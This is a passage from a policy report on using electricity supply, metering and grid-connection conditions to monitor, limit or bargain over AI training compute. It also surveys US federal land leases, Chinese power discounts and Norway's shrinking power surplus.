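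Within one town, though, a single company usually owns the grid. A government therefore has strong control over who connects on its own territory but almost none over power elsewhere. By contrast, the United States can use chip exports to influence data centers on other continents.

Control of electricity could help policymakers find large data centers and estimate their size, limit how fast compute grows, and offer power in exchange for safety or security obligations. Each use requires a different kind of control, and finding data centers and estimating their size requires the least.

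### Estimating compute from power

Suppose a data center draws 100 MW for 90 days, and an analyst wants to know how large a training run it could have completed. The estimate takes four steps:

1. Divide the site's power by the power each AI chip, or accelerator, needs with its share of servers and cooling. At 1.4 kilowatts each, 100 MW supports about 71,400 accelerators.
2. Multiply by peak speed. At 10^15 operations a second each, the site could reach 7.1 × 10^19 a second.
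3. Multiply by utilization, the share of peak speed that a real run achieves. At 35%, that leaves 2.5 × 10^19.
4. Multiply by the 7.8 million seconds in 90 days. The total is about 1.9 × 10^26 operations.

That is 19 times the EU threshold, which the site would pass in its first five days.

The estimate's inputs are consistent with Nvidia's H100 chip, which performs just under 10^15 operations a second in a common 16-bit number format. Nvidia rates a server with eight H100s at 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. The estimate adds roughly 10% for cooling and losses, which is reasonable for an efficient large site.

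The answer is different for newer chips. The table repeats the calculation for two systems from the next generation, using the ratings Parshall gives and the same 10% allowance.

| System | Power per accelerator | Accelerators at 100 MW | Peak speed (operations per second) | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.4 kW | 71,400 | 1.0 × 10^15 | 1.9 × 10^26 |
| B200, air-cooled | 1.96 kW | 51,000 | 2.25 × 10^15 | 3.1 × 10^26 |
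| GB200 NVL4, liquid-cooled | 1.65 kW | 60,600 | 2.27 × 10^15 | 3.7 × 10^26 |

Newer accelerators each draw more power but do more work per unit of energy. An analyst who estimated a building's compute from its power draw, assuming H100s when it was full of GB200s, would get about half the true figure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, 100 MW would support about ten times as much compute after five years.

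Other inputs are uncertain too. Utilization between 20% and 50% would put the H100 estimate between 1.1 and 2.8 × 10^26. Training in an 8-bit number format doubles the H100's peak speed, and an outsider could not see the change. The analyst also needs to know how much electricity the site used, which may be much less than it reserved.

Power use is therefore better for setting an upper limit on how much computing a site could have done than for measuring how much it did. A site that has drawn 1 MW for 90 days cannot have been running 70,000 H100s.

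The amount of power a government would need to watch for depends on where it sets its limit on training. With H100s and the same assumptions, a 90-day run of 10^27 operations needs about 515 MW, but a run of 10^25 needs only 5 MW and a run of 10^24 about half a megawatt. Proposed bans on training span this range. Grid rules for large loads would miss a site just below 50 MW, the line FERC suggested, even though it could perform nearly ten times the EU threshold of 10^25 operations in 90 days.

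A developer with more time needs less power. In Parshall's calculation, about 20,000 H100s drawing 32 MW finish a run of 10^27 operations in two years.

### Why a meter does not reveal the work

Most American commercial customers have smart meters that record electricity use every hour or every 15 minutes. At that resolution, an AI data center appears as a large, steady load. Ansari notes that power data alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation, molecular modeling or financial computing. Similarly, Sastry and colleagues note that finding a data center does not show which models run there, unless the owner monitors its customers' work and reports on it.

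Faster meters might show whether a data center is training AI or answering users' questions. In training, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange their results, about once a second, and power drops by around 30% during the exchange. A service that answers users' questions has no such steady rhythm, because requests arrive and finish at different times. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tried to detect the training rhythm from a single meter for the whole building. The rhythm drifts when a slow chip holds up the others, so they used a method from sonar that tracks a changing frequency.

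In their simulations, the method detected at least 96% of training runs within five minutes, with false alarms in 1% of the five-minute windows that contained no main training run. It needed a meter that takes at least two readings a second, while an ordinary smart meter takes one every 15 minutes. A 1% false alarm rate would mean about three false alarms a day, so the researchers also combined a full day's results to lower it to 0.1%.

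They then tested eight ways of hiding training. The most effective was to vary the amount of work between exchanges, which hid training in 73% of the five-minute windows. Over a full day, the detection method still caught 87% of those runs. In a small-scale trial, hiding training this way nearly doubled the compute needed to reach the same result.

The data center's power data were modeled because real measurements at that scale are proprietary. The method detects a regular rhythm, which some ordinary work shares, such as processing a large batch of documents overnight. Even a perfect detector of training would not show whether the AI model was dangerous, what data it learned from or who ordered the work.

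A grid rule requiring data centers to smooth their load could hide the training rhythm that an inspector would look for. Grid operators dislike loads that swing within a second, and data centers can smooth those swings with batteries. When Kimpson and colleagues simulated equipment that removed at least 90% of the swing near the training rhythm, detection fell to about half.

Scher and Thiergart suggest a more cooperative approach, in which the operator would run its usual, permitted work while an inspector with access to the code recorded the power draw. If later readings departed from this baseline, inspectors would check the code again. The operator would have to let inspectors see valuable secrets, at least briefly, and the inspectors would have to be sure they were seeing the real code.

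### Power data in proposed agreements

Several researchers want to use electricity data to check compliance with a future international agreement on AI. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for such agreements or for ways to verify them, and found that five included power monitoring.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) include monitoring electricity use among the ten methods in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. A government could obtain another country's grid data by spying or measure activity with its own devices, then estimate compute from the energy used. As a precedent, they cite economists who compared China's energy use with its reported economic growth and suspected that the growth was exaggerated. They warn that the method may catch only large violations, and that a violator could evade detection by putting its data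 center inside a power plant.

Agreements could also use power data from declared sites. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest that power draw may help distinguish developing AI from running it for users. Scher and Thiergart describe "power accounting", in which inspectors calculate how much power the declared chips should draw and compare that with the metered amount. A large excess would suggest undeclared chips, although the expected draw is hard to calculate for a building with several generations of chips.

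Many of the doubts come from people who want strong agreements. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favors halting the most advanced AI development, yet he and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for data centers. They estimate that 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 MW, which the reactors on some aircraft carriers can supply. A government that powered a secret site this way would leave little trace on the public grid.

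Koopmanschap and Barten think the detection of hidden sites will fail before any other part of an agreement. A 10 MW data center is visible to its utility, but it resembles a cryptocurrency mine, a paper mill or another factory that runs all night. At 1 MW it resembles a hospital or a cold store, and at 100 kilowatts it looks like an ordinary business. Monitoring also requires the utility's cooperation, and an operator with its own generators can avoid it. Policies that encourage on-site generation may make sites with their own generators look normal.

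Parshall is much more optimistic. His test case is a cluster of 16 H100s, because a draft treaty from MIRI researchers would let clusters below about that size go unregistered. It would draw about 26 kilowatts, about as much as 20 American homes use. Most businesses close at night, so their average use is about half their peak, while a cluster runs at nearly full power around the clock. In a sample of 796 buildings averaging more than 50 kilowatts, only six had use that steady in a typical month.

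These views differ less than they seem to. Koopmanschap and Barten ask whether the size of a load identifies an AI site, and it usually doesn't. Parshall assumes a government that trusts its own meters and can send inspectors to every suspicious address. If his sample were typical of the roughly 490,000 American buildings of that size, inspectors would have to visit fewer than 4,000. The sample was not random, so the real number could be quite different. His method is much better suited to finding private violators at home than to finding a rival state's secret program, because that state could falsify its own meter data.

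### Training spread over many sites

Developers used to need all the chips training a model in one place because the chips exchanged results so often. Newer methods let groups of chips work independently for many steps and combine their results occasionally. Ansari reports that startups have used this approach to train models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns) across continents, though it is unclear whether it can work for the largest models.

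An operator could also hide an island behind the meter of a larger business. Parshall estimates that 235,000 American sites use at least five times as much power as a 16-chip island and could plausibly conceal one. A run of 10^26 operations finished within two years would need about 131 such islands. If inspectors visited a random 1% of the possible hosts, they would have a 27% chance of missing every island. Visiting about 2.3% over the two years, or 2,650 sites a year, would cut that chance to 5%. For comparison, the American workplace-safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year.

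Larger runs are easier to catch this way because they need more islands. A run of 10^25 operations would need only 13, and inspectors would need about 24,000 visits a year, or about 40,000 if the operator can hide the islands in much larger hosts. Parshall also assumes that an inspector always recognizes an island, which a determined operator would try to prevent.

Utilities have found hidden loads of this size before. In British Columbia, illegal cannabis growers were stealing about 850,000 MWh a year by the early 2010s, at perhaps 4,000 sites drawing 20 to 40 kilowatts each. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power entering each part of its network with the power recorded by its customers' meters, and cut theft by more than 80%. If an AI operator paid for its power, those two measurements would match, so inspectors would have to rely on the flat load profile and the site visits.

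Searching meter data also harms people who have done nothing wrong. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers whose power use averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued.

A legal AI training run can also span several sites. A company could use five declared data centers of 40 MW each for one run, and each utility would see only its own customer. A registry linking sites to their owners and tenants would help more than better meters.

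### Slowing AI by withholding power

A government that wanted more time to prepare for powerful AI could limit the megawatts available to data centers. British Columbia's quota already limits power for AI and other data centers in the province. Sastry and colleagues describe changing the overall pace of AI progress as one use of compute, though they disagree among themselves about which uses are desirable.

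Limiting electricity would only partly limit AI. If a country froze the electricity available to AI and operators kept replacing their chips, compute could still grow about 1.6-fold a year. Parshall estimates that better training methods currently cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year. Together, the two would allow effective training to grow nearly fivefold each year on the same power supply.

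Computers are most of the cost of an AI data center, so few operators would replace them all every year. The real figure would therefore be lower, but still well above zero.

A freeze might also fail to limit training. Companies use most of their AI compute to serve users, and older estimates that Sastry and colleagues cite put that share at 80% to 90% for some firms. A developer short of power could raise its prices, serve fewer users and use the freed chips for training. If serving users took 80% of its compute, moving all of that to training could, in principle, increase its training compute fivefold without more power.

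Defenders of limits on power can reply that even an imperfect limit would delay AI development. Frontier developers are adding new sites as well as new chips, and a freeze would stop the new sites. Defenders could also propose combining a cap on power with a cap on chips, which would address efficiency directly. But if the cap on chips were effective, the cap on power would add little.

Controlling electricity may be better suited to shutting a site down completely. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if an agreement gathered all AI chips into monitored buildings, the operator could cut power to each building from a single point. MIRI's draft treaty would require owners to switch off chips whose work inspectors cannot verify, and inspectors would continuously confirm that the chips stay off. An electricity meter is good for checking this because a hall of idle computers draws much less power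 than one at work.

In a commercial building, using the same measure to stop one training run would also shut down a bank's record system and a hospital's appointment system. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale and non-AI computing out of compute rules, and using such controls only when a risk is serious enough to justify acting before harm occurs. A utility can spare non-AI computing only if the AI computers have their own power supply. A government could require separate supplies in new buildings but would struggle to add them to old ones.

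### Power in exchange for safety duties

A government could instead offer faster or firmer connections to developers that accept duties such as outside safety testing, protecting their models from theft, or promptly reporting accidents. A year's delay costs the owner of a gigawatt campus almost $9 billion in lost computing. Many safety and security duties would probably cost a small fraction of that, so a developer has good reason to accept them in return for an earlier connection.

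The offer of a grid connection gives the government the most leverage before the site opens. Once the developer is connected, the government has little left to trade unless the contract lets it respond to a breach. Officials might never order a disconnection because it would be so drastic. Moving the customer from firm to flexible service would be a more credible threat.

The company that holds the grid connection may also not be the one training the model. At Hawesville, TeraWulf owns the site and Anthropic rents it, so the lease would have to pass on any duty in the grid contract. A model trained abroad could run at the site without its developer having promised anything. Grid companies also cannot judge whether a model is safe, so an AI regulator would have to do that and issue a certificate for them to check, much as they now check planning consent.

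It is also unclear whether the safety of an AI system would count in Europe as an objective reason for treating grid customers differently. Conditions like Ireland's and Ohio's are easier to defend, because they concern power supply and cost.

### When one country holds back

A developer refused electricity in one country can build in another, and the first country may lose both the investment and its influence over how the developer behaves. If AI becomes decisive for military or economic power, a country that slows down alone could also give an advantage to a less scrupulous rival, which is why supporters of fast grid connections talk of a global race.

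Barnett and Scher (2025) compare four possible futures in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* and reject the AI race as a way to stay safe, judging that an American national project to win it would carry a high risk of both war and losing control of AI. They prefer that countries build an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to halt dangerous AI development together, before agreeing on whether to use it. They concede that a coordinated halt would be hard to carry out and would delay AI's benefits, and they leave open how international it would have to be.

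Their ratings are judgments based on the belief that the current path will probably end in catastrophe. Someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely will give more weight to the years of lost benefits and the danger of falling behind. The argument also depends on whether a rival would slow down in return, and power data could help a little with that question. Satellites can find large sites without the other country's permission. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, a classifier found every data center above 10 MW and missed all four below it. At declared sites, foreign inspectors could attach their own meters to the supply cables, so they would not have to trust the operator's.

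This objection applies less to bargaining, because accepting a light duty in exchange for an earlier grid connection need not slow a developer. A country would lose from bargaining only if the duties were so heavy that developers preferred to wait for power somewhere else.

Countries also differ in what they could achieve alone. Ireland and Norway have crowded grids and many data centers, but the companies that train the leading models are mostly American and Chinese, and they can build their next sites elsewhere. The United States has much more influence over its own developers. Its federal government can restrict chip exports through the Commerce Department alone, but to use electricity for the same purpose, it would have to persuade dozens of state commissions or ask Congress for a new law.

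## Have governments attached conditions on AI to power, land or permits?

The United States has come closest to offering AI developers an earlier start in return for safety duties. On January 14, 2025, President Biden signed an executive order that offered companies federal land for AI data centers if they secured their models and let the government evaluate them. President Trump revoked the order six months later, before any company had signed a lease under it. Governments' conditions today mostly concern who owns a data center, whose chips it uses and who its customers are.

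### The order of January 2025

Biden told the defense and energy secretaries each to find at least three federal sites, if possible, for a "frontier AI data center", according to the Federal Register's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025). The term meant a site where a company could develop a model roughly as good as the best of its day. Builders were to start by January 2026 and reach full capacity by the end of 2027, much sooner than most developers could expect to get power through an ordinary grid queue.

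In return, the secretaries were to put these duties into the leases, as far as the law and national security allowed:

- follow federal standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security, including protection of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model;
- sign a memorandum with the AI Safety Institute, the federal body that tested AI models, to "facilitate collaborative research and evaluations" of models at the site;
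- report investors, and limit the role of any that the secretaries objected to on security grounds;
- give agencies access to the models for national security work, on terms no worse than the market's;
- buy enough new clean power to match the data center's electricity use hour by hour.

The evaluation duty covered models run or stored at the site as well as those trained there, so a developer could not have avoided it by training abroad. But it fell on the data center's owner or operator, which might be only a landlord. The order also set no consequences if an evaluation found a model dangerous, so a company could have cooperated fully and kept using the model. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in August 2024 to let the institute test their models, so the duty would have changed little for them.

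The clean power requirement would probably have cost developers more than the security or testing requirements, and a developer might have turned down the offer because of it. Nobody could have built a new nuclear plant by the end of 2027, and gas plants counted as clean only if they captured at least 90% of their carbon dioxide. That left mainly solar, wind and batteries. A 1 GW data center running constantly on solar alone would need about 4 GW of panels, if they averaged 25% of their maximum output, plus enough batteries to carry the full load overnight.

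The Energy Department had lost interest in the duties on models well before Trump revoked Biden's order on July 23, 2025. That April, it asked companies about 16 possible sites in its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025), which suggested lease terms on costs and liabilities. The order that revoked Biden's, the Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), offers federal land and faster permits mainly on the basis of size, to projects that add more than 100 MW of load or commit at least $500 million. It sets no duty to secure or evaluate models. Factories that make chips, transformers or turbines for data centers can also qualify, but an ammunition plant does not fit the definitions.

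A change of president ended Biden's plan, so its short life is not evidence that developers would have refused the security duties.

### What federal leases require now

The Energy Department picked four of its 16 sites in July 2025 and invited proposals for them that autumn, according to Perkins Coie's *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power*. The four sites are Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Savannah River in South Carolina and Paducah in Kentucky. The table compares Biden's terms with the general lease requirements for Oak Ridge in the department's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025).

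| Subject | January 2025 order | Oak Ridge, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing of models | Memorandum with the AI Safety Institute | No duty listed |
| Security | Federal standards that also cover model weights | The department's site security rules |
| Foreign influence | Investors reported, and limited where necessary | Majority American ownership, disclosure of foreign ties |
| Electricity | New clean power, matched hourly | New generation on the site or in the region |
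| Government access to models | On market terms or better | No duty listed |

The list is not exhaustive, and the department can add terms when it negotiates a lease.

The ownership rules require bidders to certify that no participant is an "entity of concern", which includes companies on the Commerce Department's export blacklist and those the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. A tenant must report changes in its foreign ties within 15 business days. Reviews continue for the life of the lease, and officials can end the lease if they find a serious risk that they cannot reduce. The tenant cannot appeal the review.

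Subleases need the department's written approval as well. If TeraWulf's Hawesville campus stood on this land, the company would have needed federal consent to rent it to Anthropic. Before consenting, officials could ask about a tenant's security or testing, although the reviews they have described are about foreign influence. The rules could also miss a foreign company that rented computing over the internet from an approved operator, because it would hold no lease and might never appear in the disclosures.

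Military leases can serve defense more directly. The Air Force expects the data centers on its land to serve mainly commercial customers, but if a developer brings its own power source, the base gets first claim on that power during a grid outage, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *Have questions about the solicitation for AI data centers?*. Projects must also grow to at least 100 MW, and developers must show how they will protect local utilities from the projects' effects.

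### What the federal offers have produced

The largest project is at Paducah, the site of a uranium enrichment plant that closed in 2013. In July 2026 the Energy Department chose Brookfield to develop a 1.8 GW campus and NextEra to build the power supply, at a private cost of more than $100 billion, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). Construction should finish in 2031. The department's *Commercial AI & Energy Generation Infrastructure Program Request for Offer* for the site included ownership rules similar to Oak Ridge's.

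The department presented the project as a way to lower electricity bills. The Department of Energy's *Powering America's AI Future* links the plan to the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which also commits companies to negotiate separate rates and coordinate with grid operators. NextEra plans 2 GW of gas plants and up to 2.6 GW of batteries, and would send surplus power to the regional grid. With the campus at full load, the gas plants would have only 200 MW to spare. Losing one large turbine could eliminate that surplus, and the batteries would help for only a few hours. The gas plants would also have failed Biden's clean-power condition unless they captured their carbon.

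Other projects are less advanced. NNSA (2026), the agency that runs the country's nuclear weapons sites, chose Amentum to negotiate a lease for a 1 GW data center at Savannah River. The Army conditionally chose Carlyle for land at Fort Bliss in Texas and CyrusOne for land at Dugway in Utah (U.S. Army, *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers*, 2026). Neither announcement was a final lease. Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that by late August 2026 the Energy Department was not accepting the Oak Ridge proposals it had solicited and had turned to Ohio and Kentucky.

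Land gives the government little bargaining power if it comes without electricity. The Idaho site had up to 100,000 acres to lease, but the department would not provide access to its power network, water rights or a fiber connection, according to Hogan Lovells' *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects*. A developer there would still need its own power plant or an agreement with a utility, and could often find private land on the same terms without federal reviews. Paducah is more attractive because it already has transmission capacity.

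### Cheaper power for Chinese chips

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting power bills by up to half for some large data centers. Sites that used foreign chips, such as Nvidia's, did not qualify. ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies had complained about the cost of running domestic chips, which need roughly 30% to 50% more electricity than Nvidia's H20 for the same output.

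A 50% discount on electricity would more than cover the extra consumption. A site that needs 1.5 times as much electricity would pay 75% of the original bill, and one that needs 1.3 times as much would pay 65%. The discount would not make up for slower chips or the work of rewriting software to run on them.

The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, and the companies do not publish their power bills, so the size of the discounts and the number of data centers that received them are uncertain. It is also unclear whether the offer still stood in late 2026.

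Reuters reported the same month that Chinese officials had told data centers with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them. Companies that faced this rule would have switched with or without cheaper power, so the effect of cheaper power is hard to isolate.

If the reports are accurate, China has used electricity prices to influence how companies build AI, which Western governments have mostly only discussed. It aimed to help Chinese chipmakers and reduce dependence on American suppliers. The condition is also easy to enforce because officials can inspect the servers, whereas checking whether a company has tested its model properly is much harder.

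### Norway's customer records

Since July 1, 2026, data center operators in Norway have had to keep current records of their customers, including names, contact details and the location of each customer's equipment. The communications authority, the national security authority, the police security service, and the police and prosecutors can require information about specified customers under conditions that differ by agency but mainly concern national security and crime. Operators must respond within set times, even outside business hours, and need a representative in Norway who can answer the requests. The authorities can fine operators for deliberate or negligent violations, according to CMS, which expects the changes to add little cost.

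The rule applies whether or not the operator wants more power, so the government can't offer or withhold a grid connection to secure compliance. It does address the fear of espionage that the data center near Raufoss raised, because the security police can now find out whose equipment is in the building without deciding who gets electricity.

The rule is less useful for finding unknown AI projects. The agencies request information about specified customers, so they probably need a suspect first. The rule does not require anyone to report what a customer's computers do. An operator that rents a data hall to a cloud company may also not know who the cloud company's thousands of users are.

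Norway's government has also considered what data centers are used for. In its 2025 data center strategy, it distinguished ordinary digital services from cryptocurrency mining and considered a planning ban on mining, according to CMS's *What is new in the Norwegian data centre sector?* (2025). It also called for critical public functions to run from data centers in Norway or allied countries. CMS thought the then-proposed priority rule for national security could make security-related customers more attractive to operators, because hosting them might help a data center get power. The licenses planned for 2027 could add conditions on use, but the government has not yet written them.

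### Proposals to trade permits for security

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has proposed "special compute zones", where the federal government would speed the construction of very large AI clusters and developers would accept strong security measures in return. This is close to Biden's offer, with more emphasis on speed.

The best argument for such a trade is that a company bears only part of the loss if a foreign government steals its model. The rest falls on the country, so the company will probably spend less on protection than the country would like. Faster permits can compensate the company for spending more, without a subsidy.

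The main weakness of a security condition in a lease is that securing one site protects only that site. Developers copy a model's weights to every data center that serves its users, and a thief can target the least protected copy. The condition would therefore have to cover the company's other sites, and a developer with enough power elsewhere would have little reason to accept that. A general law avoids this problem because a developer cannot escape it by choosing another site.

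No country appears to have a law that makes a grid connection depend on the safety of an AI system. Existing AI safety laws apply regardless of where the electricity comes from. California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and the EU's AI Act also uses a compute threshold.

When power and permit rules separate AI from other computing, they tend to favor AI. British Columbia set aside 300 of its 400 MW for AI. Under Trump's order, a data center's load counts toward the 100 MW threshold only if it is dedicated to AI work, so a large site for storing video would not qualify on that basis. Britain helps its "AI Growth Zones" with planning and grid connections. It selects the zones for their land, power and readiness to build, and does not require the companies that use them to submit models to the government institute that tests advanced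 models.

### Have pauses slowed AI?

The pauses in Norway, New York and Texas, and the votes against data centers in American counties, were meant to address problems such as utility bills, water or the grid. These pauses apply to a bank's server hall as well as to a site for training the most advanced AI models, and a developer cannot get an exemption by being more careful with its AI.

Federal land offers a partial way around local refusals. The Trump administration is using it to speed up AI and overcome growing opposition, according to SEJ's *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026). Local zoning does not bind federal property in Oak Ridge, although the Energy Department promised to coordinate with the city. States keep some control through electricity. Kentucky's utility commission, for example, must still approve the power agreement for Paducah.

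The evidence that pauses change developers' plans is mixed. In Norway, only 6 of the 24 reservations due by August 2027 can go ahead as normal, which is good evidence of delay on paper. The effect on AI is much less certain, because some of those projects would have been late anyway and others have nothing to do with training models. Any effect would also be small, because all the capacity reserved for Norwegian data centers in 2026 came to 4.2 GW, about 8% of the 50 GW that the world's large AI projects together need.

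Texas halted permits for only a few months. The results of its first group study were not due until April 2027, so the halt probably caused most developers little delay. A pause delays a project only if it lasts longer than the wait for transformers, turbines and power lines.

Singapore provides stronger evidence, from before the AI boom. It stopped approving new data centers in 2019 because of their demand for land and electricity, and ended the pause in 2022. In 2023 it awarded about 80 MW to four operators. Developers went to Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait. The research firm DC Byte counted about 10 MW of data centers there in 2021 and more than 1 GW by 2024, including projects planned or under construction. Johor also had cheaper land and power, so the pause does not explain all of the growth, but developers built many of the new sites to serve customers in Singapore.

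Singapore's pause therefore seems to have moved data centers rather than prevented them, and it moved them out of reach of Singapore's own regulators.

None of these cases shows a leading AI company training a model later, or with fewer chips, because of a pause. Outsiders would struggle to detect this, because these companies use many sites and seldom explain why a model is late. A pause of several years in Virginia or Texas would be a better test, since American developers would have much more trouble replacing that much capacity elsewhere.

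## What friction between countries does the competition for power create?

Singapore's pause sent data centers to Malaysia, where they use Malaysian power. Data centers can also affect a neighboring country's power supply without moving there, if the two countries share a grid. If a new data center in Norway uses power that a Norwegian company previously sold to Denmark, the Danish buyer has to get it elsewhere, often at a higher price.

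### Norway's shrinking surplus

In 2025 Norway generated 161 TWh, used 138 TWh and exported the other 23 TWh, a record, according to NVE's *Status og utvikling i kraftsystemet 2025-2030* (2026). Mild weather and plentiful water in the north explain part of this surplus. With normal weather it would be about 15 TWh, and NVE expects that to fall to about 4 TWh by 2030.

Data centers account for less than half of the fall in Norway's power surplus. NVE expects the country's electricity use, adjusted for weather, to rise by 15 TWh, including 5 TWh from data centers. A single gas-processing plant in the far north, Melkøya, will have nearly as much effect as the data centers, because replacing its gas turbines with grid power will raise demand by 3 TWh and cut generation by 1.4 TWh. Norway has also built almost no wind power since 2022. If data centers stopped growing today, the surplus in 2030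 would still be only about 9 TWh.

NVE's *Metode for framskriving av strømforbruk i datasentre* (2026) explains how NVE estimated data center demand. In March 2026 new data centers held reservations for 3,500 MW. At 70% average use they would consume 21.5 TWh a year, more than Norway's normal surplus. NVE then gives each project a 75% chance if construction has begun, 50% if the investors have committed themselves, and 25% if it has only a reservation. It allows an average of five years between the reservation and the first phase, then three to five more to reach full load.

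NVE admits that those percentages are rough because the industry is young. Few Norwegian data center projects have been canceled so far, so the estimate could be too low. By October, reservations had grown to about 4,200 MW, or nearly 26 TWh by the same formula.

Other forecasts range from a modest surplus to a deficit. Statnett expects total demand to rise by 9 to 23 TWh between 2025 and 2031 (Øvrebø 2026, *Strømforbruket*). If generation reaches the 161 TWh that NVE expects for 2030, Norway would have between a surplus of 13 TWh and a deficit of 1 TWh. In 2025, the consulting company DNV forecast net imports of up to 5 TWh a year in the early 2030s (*Norway’s green energy industry sector stalling*). It repeated the warning in December 2026, saying a deficit was possible by 2032 (Pedersen 2026, *Data centres could push Norway into a power deficit by 2032*). The analysis firm StormGeo instead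 forecasts a surplus of 4 TWh in 2035, partly because it expects developers to build fewer of the planned data centers (Energiomstillingen 2026, *Uke 44*).

Klassekampen's *Over halvparten av Norges kraftoverskudd kan gå til datasentre innen 2027* (2026) uses Statnett numbers to suggest that new data centers could take 60% of Norway's power surplus by the end of 2027. This widely read figure looks too high, because 60% of a normal surplus would be 9 TWh, nearly twice the growth NVE expects by 2030. The calculation is probably based on new sites filling up much faster than NVE expects.

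In the short run, weather matters more than any of this. Norway's net exports fell from 4.4 TWh in the second quarter of 2025 to 2.0 TWh in the second quarter of 2026 (NVE, 2026), a drop equal to most of what Norwegian data centers use in a year. *Lite vann setter Sør-Norges kraftberedskap på prøve* (Teige, 2026) reported that by late November, reservoirs in southern Norway were at their lowest recorded level for the season and the country was importing more power than it exported. NVE's director, Kjetil Lund, expected very high prices at times but thought there would be enough power.

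### What the importing countries lose

Tor Reier Lilleholt, an analyst at Volue, estimated in Bloomberg's *Norway’s Power Supply to Europe Threatened by Low Hydro Levels* (2025) that Norway's power exports to Britain may fall from 10 TWh in 2024 to 2 TWh in 2030. He attributed the fall to new wind and solar power across Europe, and he expected the cables to stay in use with a more balanced flow. Falling net exports are therefore poor evidence that data centers have taken power from the British.

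Norway's neighbors value its hydropower most in cold, calm hours, when their own wind farms produce little and Norwegian reservoirs can respond within minutes. In the first quarter of 2025, when there was little wind over much of Europe, Norway exported power about 90% of the time. How much it can export in such hours depends on its generating capacity rather than its yearly surplus. NVE estimates that the lowest capacity likely to be available exceeds peak demand by 2.6 GW today and will exceed it by 1.2 GW in 2030. Countries in the same cold spell could then count on about half as much power from Norway.

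Sweden is heading the same way. Its grid operator expects the Nordic power surplus to fall from about 53 TWh in 2026 to 29 TWh in 2030, and Sweden's surplus by 65%, to 12 TWh, according to Argus. The Nordic decline of 24 TWh is less than 1% of the EU's electricity use, so most of Europe would barely notice it, but Denmark, Finland and northern Germany have more reason to worry.

### What European market rules allow

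A common European algorithm matches bids from power plants and buyers, and electricity generally flows toward higher prices as far as the lines allow. The Norwegian government doesn't decide each day how much to export. When a Norwegian data center buys power, it raises the price at home and so reduces exports, without breaking any rule.

A ban on power exports would generally conflict with the European Economic Area agreement, which forbids quantitative limits on exports, with narrow exceptions such as public security. EU law also requires grid operators to offer traders at least 70% of the capacity of their cross-border lines, although Norway has delayed adopting the regulation that contains this rule.

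In 2026, members of the Norwegian parliament from the left-wing party Rødt proposed letting Statnett cut export capacity whenever the main reservoirs fell below their median level. They also wanted to renegotiate the agreements on the German and British cables. They argued that net exports had grown and that prices had been historically high (Stortinget's *Innst. 374 S* (2026)).

Such a rule might have saved some water in the autumn of 2026, but by late November it would have done little because Norway was already a net importer. Norway can import about 9,000 MW through its links to other countries, but neighbors that lost Norwegian power in a week with little wind might be less willing to supply Norway in a dry one.

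Norway could reduce exports more easily by not replacing old cables. Trade rules restrict how a country uses its existing cables, but they probably don't oblige it to build new ones. Two of the cables to Denmark, Skagerrak 1 and 2, reach the end of their technical life in 2026. Statnett is considering whether to replace them and could apply for a license in 2027 at the earliest. The Rødt party wanted to stop the study of a replacement.

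The Norwegian government would rather produce more power. Energy minister Terje Aasland wants to halve the time it takes to plan and expand the grid, and to make it harder for municipalities to block power lines (*Norway faces its own energy shortage*, Norway's News in English, 2026). This shifts the conflict from one with Norway's neighbors to one with Norwegian villages.

### Foreign owners and local power

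Foreign companies are the main users of the largest Norwegian sites. The table shows the planned maximum power draw of three of these sites, based on figures Kayser-Bril collected, and the energy each would use if it averaged 70% of that maximum, as NVE assumes.

| Site | User | Maximum power | Energy in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamar | TikTok | 150 MW | 0.9 TWh |
| Skien | Google | 240 MW | 1.5 TWh |
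| Narvik | OpenAI, as planned | 290 MW | 1.8 TWh |

Together they would use about 4.2 TWh, roughly the entire surplus that NVE expects Norway to have in 2030.

It is often hard to tell a data center's nationality from the company names attached to it. The TikTok site's developer, Green Mountain, is a Norwegian company that the Israeli property group Azrieli bought in 2021. At Narvik, the Norwegian conglomerate Aker is one of the builders. A politician who wants to keep power for "Norwegian" companies would have to decide whether to judge nationality by the landlord, the landlord's owner or the tenant.

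The benefits are also mixed. A study by Menon Economics for the digitalization ministry found that data centers create about four times as much value per employee as the average mainland business, according to Energiomstillingen. This is partly because they employ so few people. Per unit of electricity, they create about as much value as most energy-intensive industry, but far less than chemicals. Much of the value is profit, which foreign owners can take out of the country after tax. The wider economic effects are greatest during construction.

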